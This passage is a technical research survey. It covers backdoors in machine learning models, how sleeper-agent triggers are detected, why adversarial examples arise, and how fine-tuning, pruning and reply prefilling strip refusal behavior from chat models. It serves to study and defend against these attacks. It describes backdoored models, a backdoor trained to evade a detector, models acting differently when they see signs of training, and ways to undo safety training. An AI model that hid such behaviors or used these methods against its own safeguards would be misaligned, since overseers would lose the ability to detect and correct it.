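An auditor with access to the weights can do more than check a model's answers, but even this access has limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure accuracy on applications it has held back. But the firm may keep a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

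If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can provably backdoor any classifier so that someone who can query the clean and backdoored versions, but can't look inside them, has no feasible way to find even one input on which they differ. A second result shows that, for certain simple networks with random features, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. This result assumes that particular problems in cryptography and statistics are hard. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) lists later extensions, including one for a class of deep networks that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

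The second result limits coarse-graining because an efficient coarse-graining scheme followed by an efficient safety check is itself an efficient algorithm. The combination must therefore give practically the same verdicts on clean and backdoored networks of this kind. It can avoid certifying the backdoored networks as safe only by not certifying the clean ones either.

An easier task is to recognize the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

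1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a new function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the new function with the trigger, and has to say which.

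With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ leaves out a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can do well if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender can win by retraining. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function, few enough that the sample probably includes none of the altered inputs, then trains a new function on this sample and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. A smaller ε allows larger samples and better predictions, so the trigger of a rarer backdoor is easier to recognize when it appears, even though the backdoor is harder to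 detect with average measures.

In general, this strategy takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the broad class of all programs of moderate size. Some narrower classes do allow a fast defense.

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer. A random input follows a given path of k questions with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the original tree has 1,000 possible answers and the backdoor changes the answer for one input in 10¹². Any input that follows the same paths as a trigger in both the original and altered trees also gets a changed answer, so the two paths must contain at least 40 questions in total. If the trigger is chosen at random, the chance that its path in the original tree has 20 or more questions is at most 0.1 percent.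 Its path in the altered tree is therefore almost certainly longer than 20 questions, and the defender can flag any input whose path there is that long. The warning sign is a branch that ordinary inputs almost never use, so a scheme that prunes branches with the lowest average use would remove it first.

These defenses rely on the attacker needing a method that works for a randomly chosen trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the altered function might look as natural as the original, and the defender would have no basis for detecting the backdoor.

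Theoretical results are more encouraging for backdoors installed only by poisoning training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on examples. Any procedure that installs such a backdoor also learns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and recover the rule. In tests on four language models, attack success and the defender's accuracy in reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance level when it was cryptographically hard to learn. But the defender needs examples labeled as triggers, which an auditor usually lacks.

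### Small triggers and large behaviors

The trigger in the coding version of *Sleeper Agents* was a single digit in a year, but its effect inside the model was large. Anthropic showed this with a linear probe, which scores a prompt by projecting its activations onto one direction. To find the direction, the researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded its activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one from the other. They used neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The probe still separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC above 99 percent. As expected, the same method failed on a model without a backdoor.

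Slightly less than halfway through the network, the top principal component of the activations on coding questions separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Activations on questions about other subjects barely moved along this direction, even when the questions contained the same year, so the direction seems to represent the coming misbehavior, not just the date.

The variance along the backdoor direction depends on how many of the prompts contain the trigger, so this is a weaker counterexample than it looks to the worry that backdoors lie in low-variance directions. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, instead of half of them, the trigger would contribute about 250,000 times less variance, and the direction could easily fall below the cutoff. An auditor who already has triggered prompts can therefore use principal components to find the backdoor, but one who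 has only ordinary inputs probably can't.

The probe can be built without triggered prompts, but it has nothing to detect until one arrives. It could serve as an alarm while the model is in use, but it would not find the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting misbehavior when it occurs.

In the backdoors that Antoun and colleagues studied, too, the directions that detected a trigger did not always control the behavior. A coarse description might well keep the directions for French, which many ordinary inputs use, and lose those that detect the trigger's three odd words. The description would then be accurate once the behavior had started, but it could not predict which inputs would start it.

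### Traces of the trigger

Training can also leave traces of the trigger in the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to train in the backdoor. Their scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and samples its continuations under 510 settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior. It caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. A coarse description might discard this evidence if it dropped memorized text, as the edit by Merullo and colleagues did.

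The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to partial or altered versions. In a model with 270 million parameters, one of the trigger's five tokens set off the behavior about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words could also elicit harmful responses. This tolerance for inexact triggers makes the search much easier than the count of 3 × 10²³ suggests, but an auditor can't rely on it, because some backdoors, such as those of Souly and colleagues, are precise. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a trigger more specific.

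Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use the weakness of average-based descriptions to test for hidden behavior. They train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but sees no examples of the hidden behavior. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and look for groups where the activations differ.

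One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but the test still ranked them first among the 518 groups. The signal appeared early in training, before the backdoor worked reliably. When the researchers trained the model to evade the test, the group fell as low as 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13 percent of triggered prompts.

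The method needs prompts that are close in meaning to the trigger, and the researchers had included a few groups of such prompts by hand. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no such prompts exist. The evasion test also covered only one backdoor.

Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its original version, uses several clean fine-tuned models to establish what changes are normal, and ranks every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Attackers who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Even when the method finds the trigger, undoing the weight changes that revealed it may not remove the backdoor. After Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original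 values, the attack still succeeded 97 percent of the time.

### Do planted backdoors resemble the ones that matter?

Researchers have tested these detectors mainly on backdoors planted by fine-tuning, which may be too easy to detect. Anthropic cautions that its sleeper agents may represent misbehavior so prominently because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or giving bad medical advice. For each model, they averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent,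 even with ten times as many interactions.

The researchers attribute these traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking even when the text is about something else. In the false-fact models, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text removed most of the trace, and the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

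In the largest training set of Souly and colleagues, ordinary text outweighed poisoned text by about 600,000 to one. Haselhorst and colleagues put the trigger in about 5 percent of the training examples for their own backdoors, so a detector's success on those models is weak evidence that it would find a backdoor from pretraining. They also tested two Chinese models for censorship of politically sensitive topics, which they had not planted. The signal was weaker than for any of the planted backdoors, which is another reason for caution. For one of the two models, it was barely distinguishable from normal variation.

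Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for hidden behavior that arises naturally, such as a model cooperating when it sees signs of training and stopping when those signs are missing. The trigger for such behavior would be rare in tests but might be common in actual use. Nobody would have chosen the trigger at random, so the paper's positive results don't carry over directly. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that retraining would help, since a similar learning process produced the behavior. But they suggest that the developer's access to the full training data and a record of training may be enough to find the trigger, even if the finished network is too obscure to analyze.

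## Are adversarial examples carried by directions with little variance?

A network can fail on chosen inputs even if nobody has planted a backdoor. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Usually, the attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too little for a person to notice, but an otherwise accurate classifier mislabels it. To find the change, the attacker typically calculates how each pixel affects the network's error and adjusts all the pixel values slightly in the direction that increases it, often repeating this many times.

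If adversarial changes lay mainly in directions along which ordinary images barely vary, a variance cutoff would discard the directions an attacker uses. This can happen in simple models, but experiments on real image classifiers support only a weaker version of the claim.

### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that the feature tends to agree with the label. An attacker who can add any small change δ from an allowed set reduces this average to

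E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls robust usefulness. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data but has a negative robust usefulness, because a small change can reverse it.

To show that networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled. For each image, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that class's label. A picture of a dog might therefore be labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. They chose the targets at random in one version of the training set and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labeling every dog "cat".

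| Training set | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The fixed rule makes the task especially hard, because a classifier that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would mislabel every real dog. To score 43.7 percent, a classifier must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds for real images.

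The random version is weaker evidence because the changes could contain faint traces of the target's visible features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy. This explanation is less convincing for the fixed rule, because any faint traces have to compete with the much stronger visible features of the original class.

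Not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that don't fool other models and from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful. Ilyas and colleagues extracted these features from classifiers trained on labeled images, so their results don't show that the same features would help with a different task.

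The experiment also doesn't measure variance. The definition rescales every feature to variance 1, which removes the quantity that a variance cutoff uses.

### A linear example

A linear model shows how low variance can make a feature easy to attack. Suppose the inputs are independent of one another and have mean 0, and the label y is +1 or −1 equally often. Take an input coordinate x with standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the label. Least squares, which minimizes the average squared error, gives it the weight

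w = Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = ρs / s² = ρ/s

If s is 0.01 and ρ is 0.1, the weight is 10. The coordinate's contribution to the output, 10x, has a variance of 0.01, so it accounts for 1 percent of the label's variance. Yet moving the coordinate by 0.1 shifts the output by 1, enough to turn a prediction of 0.5 into −0.5. If the model has 100 other coordinates with variance 1, this one has a millionth of the total variance, so principal components analysis would drop it.

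The rescaled feature is x/s, and a change of size ε reduces its usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε/s. The feature is non-robust once ε exceeds ρs, which is 0.001 here. For a coordinate with the same correlation and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0.1. The table shows what a change of 0.1 does to four coordinates.

| Standard deviation | Correlation with label | Weight | Share of label's variance | Shift in output | Robust usefulness |
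|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 1 | −9.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not useful to begin with |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.001 | −0.09 |

A low-variance coordinate that is unrelated to the label gets no weight, so it does no harm. A coordinate with ordinary variance can also be non-robust if it barely predicts the label, but its weight is then too small to matter by itself.

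Many coordinates that are each weakly correlated with the label can still matter together. Suppose a model has 10,000 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.005 with the label, and a weight of 0.005. Together they explain 25 percent of the label's variance. An attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.02 in the harmful direction shifts the output by 1. No direction in this model has low variance, so adversarial examples don't require low-variance directions.

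Ilyas and colleagues analyze a related model, in which the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points. The best classifier again divides by the variance in each direction. For a fixed total variance, they prove that a certain kind of attack does the least damage when the variance is equal in all directions. They also show that training on attacked inputs, called adversarial training, makes the classifier treat low-variance directions as more uncertain and rely on them less.

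### Principal components of real images

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial images have unusually large coefficients on low-ranked principal components. They whitened each image by dividing each component's coefficient by its standard deviation on ordinary images, which would turn a shift of 0.1 in the low-variance coordinate above into a shift of 10. On three collections of images, the spread of each image's lowest-ranked whitened coefficients separated adversarial from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.92. When they required adversarial images to have a spread typical of clean images, their attack failed on every handwritten digit they tried and on 92 percent of CIFAR-10 images.

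However, whitening magnifies any change in a low-variance direction, whether or not the network responds to it. One tested attack changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that hardly matter, so it inevitably alters the image in directions in which clean images never vary. The detector can therefore show that an image is abnormal without showing that the low-ranked components changed the network's answer.

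In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) traced the result for handwritten digits to the borders of the images. Each digit is centered on a larger grid, so the border pixels are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist mostly of these pixels and contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Typical attacks make the border pixels slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and they found no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images. They also made adversarial digits that left all the later components unchanged and escaped the detector.

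They then tested a defense in which the classifier sees only the leading components of each digit. In a simple fully connected network, an attack had to change the image nearly three times as much when the classifier used 25 components as when it used all 784, so low-variance directions did make that network easier to attack. But even with 25 components, it was easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network, the standard type for images. Projecting the digits onto their leading components did not make a convolutional network more robust.

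### Spatial frequencies

Most of the variance in natural images is in low spatial frequencies, which are broad patches of light and color. Fine, high-frequency patterns vary much less, but they can be informative. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested a classifier on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only the high frequencies. People could barely see what remained, but the classifier was right about half the time.

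Yin and colleagues also measured the frequencies of adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images. For a normally trained classifier, the changes were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they contained a larger share of high frequencies than natural images do. This could explain why adversarial images can look abnormal after whitening even though attacks don't need the low-ranked components.

The classifier was sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker can still exploit many frequencies after the high ones are removed. Other researchers had proposed JPEG compression as a defense because it discards fine detail, but it did not stop attacks. Yin and colleagues argue that this failure is to be expected, since an attacker who searches the lower frequencies will easily find errors there.

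After adversarial training, attacks on the classifier were instead concentrated in low frequencies, as natural images are. The directions an attacker uses therefore depend on how a network was trained as well as on the data. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on images with simulated fog, a low-frequency disturbance, from 90 to 73 percent.

### Kernel eigenvalues

Variance in the input may be the wrong quantity to test, because a network can amplify some directions and suppress others. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used a measure that takes the network into account. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) is large when a small change to the weights affects the network's outputs on x and x′ in similar ways. In extremely wide networks the kernel stays fixed during training, and the trained network's output is a sum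 of features, one for each eigenvector vᵢ of the kernel matrix on the training set:

fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) · (Θ(x) · vᵢ) · (vᵢ · Y)

Here λᵢ is the eigenvalue, Y is the list of training labels, and Θ(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input. As in the linear example, the formula divides a feature's agreement with the labels by a measure of its size. On a training input, Θ(x) · vᵢ is proportional to λᵢ, so dividing by λᵢ cancels that factor, but an attacker looks for inputs where this cancellation fails.

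Tsilivis and Kempe attacked each feature separately in two tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with photographs of cars and airplanes. The robust features tended to have the largest eigenvalues, and a network learns those features first. This is the best evidence in these studies linking small eigenvalues to low robustness.

A cutoff would not cleanly separate robust features from non-robust ones, though. Many of the first 100 features were useful but non-robust. The second task had 10,000 training images and therefore 10,000 features, so keeping the top 1 percent would still include many that an attacker could reverse. Tsilivis and Kempe also tried keeping only the robust features, but this did not produce a classifier that was both reasonably accurate and robust.

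Adversarial examples calculated from the idealized kernel, without access to the trained weights, reduced the accuracy of wide two-layer networks to zero, showing that the kernel captured real vulnerabilities. In more ordinary networks, the kernel changes during training. Adversarial training changed it faster than standard training did and gave more weight to its 20 largest eigenvalues.

### Interference between features

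A more recent explanation doesn't depend on variance at all. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions of the features can't then all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, a later layer that reads feature j gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

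where the sum runs over the other features. Suppose the overlaps vⱼ · vᵢ are all 0.05 in size, with random signs. If an ordinary input activates ten other features at strength 1, the interference is typically about 0.16. An attacker who shifts 1,000 features by only 0.02 each, choosing the signs so that the effects add up, produces an interference of 1. A description that lists the active features but ignores their overlaps could be accurate on ordinary inputs and fail completely on this one.

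*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training keeps interference low on average, while adversarial training limits it in the worst case. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, but SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they take as an indirect sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more SAE latents than clean ones. In the last group of layers, the stronger of two attacks raised the number of active latents from 126 to 351.

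Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a simple linear classifier. If a matrix W turns the input into a smaller internal representation, and the classifier scores classes j and k by comparing this representation with directions wⱼ and wₖ, the best small change from class j to class k is proportional to

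Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Attacks found by following the gradient of the classifier's error step by step pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical). When the network had only two internal dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent with two classes to 11.1 percent with eight. With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

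The same paper also describes two models that use the same principal subspace but are vulnerable to different attacks. An attack that turns class 1 into class 2 leaves the inputs for class 3 unchanged in one model but changes them strongly in the other. The models differ in the angle between the features inside that subspace. Knowing which principal components a network uses is therefore not enough to predict how it will fail.

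In real image classifiers, superposition explains the form of some attacks better than it explains why they succeed. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the final output of CIFAR-10 classifiers and used the angles between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten removed most of the interference they could measure there, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

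In a preliminary test, they also fed adversarial images to a 12-layer image network and replaced the activations, one layer at a time, with an SAE's reconstruction, which leaves out some detail. If the attack depended on that detail, the network should have recovered. At three of the four layers tested, accuracy on the adversarial images rose from zero to only 1 or 2 percent, although the network still classified 99 percent of clean images correctly. At the fourth layer it rose to 11 percent, but the SAE also cut accuracy on clean images to 86 percent. Most of the attack therefore passed through what the SAE keeps.

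### When low variance makes a direction dangerous

In the linear example, a low-variance direction is dangerous only if it helps to predict the label and training gives it a large weight. Training on limited, noisy data, or with a penalty on large weights, replaces the weight ρ/s with

w = ρs / (s² + r)

where r plays the same role as the threshold σ²/η in the idealized network of Howard and colleagues. For a given correlation, the weight is largest when the variance s² equals r. If ρ is 0.1 and r is 10⁻⁴, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a weight of 5, while standard deviations of 1 and 0.0001 both give a weight of about 0.1. So the easiest directions to exploit are close to the network's own cutoff, and directions far below it are nearly harmless. An analyst who keeps 99 percent of the variance may set a much higher cutoff and drop the dangerous ones.

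The danger also depends on how far an attacker can move along each direction. With least-squares weights, moving a coordinate by one standard deviation shifts the output by ρ, whatever the coordinate's variance. Low variance therefore helps an attacker only if they can push the coordinate far outside its normal range. In the example, a change of 0.1 was ten standard deviations. The limits set on image attacks usually allow such changes, because they cap the change to each pixel or to the whole image regardless of how much the data varies in each direction.

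These experiments all used toy models or image networks, so they don't establish that low-variance directions carry attacks on language models. Someone who attacks a language model through its prompt must choose whole tokens, so they can produce only activations that some text produces. It is unclear how far any text can push activations along a low-variance direction beyond their usual range. Superposition probably occurs in language models too. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 dimensions to score more than 128,000 tokens, but they leave open whether interference governs attacks on the largest networks.

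## Why can a small change of the weights undo safety training?

Small changes to a network's weights, like an attacker's changes to an input image, can cause failures that average performance doesn't reveal. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and people often modify the weights afterwards. They fine-tune the model for a new task, prune it by removing weights, or quantize it by rounding each weight to fewer bits so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. They usually check that the model still performs well on average, but its refusals can weaken even when it does.

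### Stiff and sloppy directions

Each eigenvector of the Fisher matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small step along that combination. In many scientific models the eigenvalues fall off roughly geometrically over many powers of ten. Physicists call the few combinations with large eigenvalues stiff and the many with small ones sloppy. An experimenter needs about 10¹⁰ times as much data to measure one combination as precisely as another if its eigenvalue is 10¹⁰ times smaller.

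Coarse-graining can produce sloppiness, as Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) showed in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*. In one of their examples, particles hop along a line, and seven parameters set the probabilities that a particle stays put or jumps up to three sites either way. After a single step, an observer can measure all seven equally well. After many steps, the easiest combinations to measure are the three that set the change in the number of particles, their average drift and how fast they spread. The remaining combinations affect only the finer shape of the particles' distribution, and their eigenvalues shrink much faster.

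A simulated magnet with 13 parameters behaved similarly. As Machta and colleagues observed fewer and fewer of its spins, the eigenvalues for temperature and magnetic field hardly shrank, while the others fell at each step. The stiff directions were the relevant ones in the renormalization sense.

In both examples only the observations changed, so whether a direction is sloppy depends on what is observed. Machta and colleagues expect no such hierarchy in experiments that measure one parameter at a time.

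Neural networks also have very uneven Fisher spectra. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) describes a classifier with about 270,000 parameters but only a handful of stiff directions, one for each class. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the vast majority of eigenvalues in typical deep networks are extremely small. Ignoring the sloppy directions coarse-grains a model's parameters, whereas Kadanoff's blocks coarse-grain a system's states. *Invariance before structure* (2026) draws the same distinction.

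### Two matrices for the same weights

Suppose a model's loss on some set of inputs is at a minimum, and let δ be a small change to the weights. The loss then rises by

ΔL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher matrix averaged over those inputs. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use a separate matrix for each ability, such as refusing harmful requests, and average it only over examples of that ability.

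The choice of inputs can change the answer enormously. In the invented example below, the weights move by 0.1 along a single direction.

| Inputs | Curvature along the direction | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average text | 0.01 | ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005 |
| Safety prompts | 1,000 | ½ × 1,000 × 0.1² = 5 |

A rise of 5 means the probability of a safe answer typically falls by a factor of about 150. This direction would count as sloppy in a ranking based on the first matrix.

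Both numbers can be right only if safety prompts are rare. If they are a fraction p of the average text, they contribute 1,000p to its curvature, and no other input can contribute a negative amount. 1,000p can therefore be at most 0.01, so at most one input in 100,000 is a safety prompt.

The formula also leaves out a first-order term, gᵀδ, where g is the slope of the loss. Springer and colleagues assume the model starts out optimal for every ability, so that each slope is zero. But training on a mixture of data pushes only the average slope toward zero. A slope of 10 on one input in 100,000 adds just 0.0001 to the average, and a tiny opposite slope on the other inputs can cancel it. A step of 0.001 along that slope changes the safety loss by 0.01, while the curvature adds only 0.0005. For small steps, the slope therefore matters more than the curvature, and reversing a step that raises the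 safety loss would lower it.

Measurements on real models are less clear-cut than this example. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated one Fisher matrix from 100 safety prompts, with refusals as the correct answers, and another from 100 science questions. The safety curvature was more concentrated, with the top direction holding 49 percent of the total in the 64 strongest directions, compared with 27 percent for science. But extra safety training reduced the largest safety eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, so the safer model was flatter on these prompts.

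Such flatness doesn't guarantee robustness. Guo and colleagues calculated the matrix from the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which approaches zero as refusal becomes certain. Suppose a model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and a is 7, so it refuses 99.9 percent of the time. If a change to the weights lowers a to −7, the model complies 99.9 percent of the time and the loss rises by 7, whereas an estimate from the slope and curvature at the starting point gives a rise of only about 0.1.

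### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned two chat models on 100 ordinary instructions with no harmful content. They measured the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer (the attack success rate) and the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
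| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 64% | 74% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 75% | 69% | 55% |

Qwen fits the two-matrix picture fairly well. Llama fits it less well because it lost 14 points on a knowledge test, which is too large a loss for a sloppy change.

After fine-tuning, the models still contained information about which requests were harmful. Ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to zero. In a version of Llama with extra safety training, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 60 to 2 percent. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activations from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model, which restored 97 percent of the lost preference for refusal over compliance. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly disrupts the last steps, which turn a recognized danger into a refusal.

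Training on harmless data can move the weights along the few directions that matter for refusal. This is puzzling because random steps should do almost no harm. In a space of a billion weights, on average only a hundred-millionth of a random step's squared length lies along any ten chosen directions. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning differs because the curvature of its loss can bend its path. Even if training starts at right angles to the sensitive directions, its displacement along them can grow as the square of the training time t. The harm depends on the square of that displacement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴, a rate at which doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16.

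This proof covers only the early part of training, under conditions that may not hold for a given model. As a practical test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much each weight change overlapped with the stiff safety directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was generally larger for the datasets that made the model more harmful, with one exception. The overlap did not reliably predict harmfulness when they used LoRA, a method that takes less compute and restricts each weight change to a small number of directions.

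LoRA also delayed the damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments. With LoRA, the attack success rate on the standard Llama model was 2 percent after 100 examples and 45 percent after 5,000.

### Small sets of weights that carry refusal

In the earlier *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for refusal in the Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then removed weights that were important for the first task but not the second. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing less than 3 percent of the weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100 percent. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent originally.

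The same study found a similar pattern for directions within each weight matrix. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions greatly weakened refusal. After one such edit, the model complied with 71 percent of plain harmful requests and had a general accuracy of 58 percent.

This is direct evidence that a weight can be important for safety without being among the most important on average. It doesn't show that the weights behind refusal rank near the bottom on ordinary instructions. Wei and colleagues excluded only the weights that ranked highest on those instructions, typically around the top 5 percent, so a compression scheme that keeps half the weights might keep many of the ones that matter for refusal. When they removed the weights most important for safety without excluding any, general accuracy fell to about 35 percent, so the strongest safety weights were also important for much else.

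Fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the weights most important for safety are frozen. Wei and colleagues froze 67 percent of a model's weights, chosen by their importance for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary examples. Attacks still succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent when every weight could change. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new ways for the model to bypass the original safety mechanism.

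### Safety training that acts on the first few tokens

Refusal can also be concentrated at the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fed harmful answers to chat models and to the versions of them that had not gone through safety training, then measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

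Those few tokens had a large effect. Without safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 69 percent of a set of 330 dangerous requests. When the researchers began its replies with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. When they began a safety-trained model's reply with part of a harmful answer, the model often continued that answer, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to more than 50 percent as they supplied more tokens.

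Fine-tuning on harmful examples produced the largest gradients at these same early positions. After six training steps, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 88 percent.

Averaging over a whole reply makes a change to a few tokens look small. If safety training alters five tokens of a 325-token refusal, the average change per token is about 1.5 percent of the average change at those five. A coarse-grained description of the network could therefore have a low average error per token and still miss the tokens that determine whether the rest of the reply is safe.

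Newer methods can make safety training less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as a standard method did over the whole reply. The effect was almost as large between tokens 20 and 100. The models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of a reply.

### Small singular values

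A weight matrix amplifies some directions of its input and nearly cancels others. The amplification factors are its singular values. One common form of compression drops the directions with the smallest singular values, which keeps the squared error in the matrix as low as possible.

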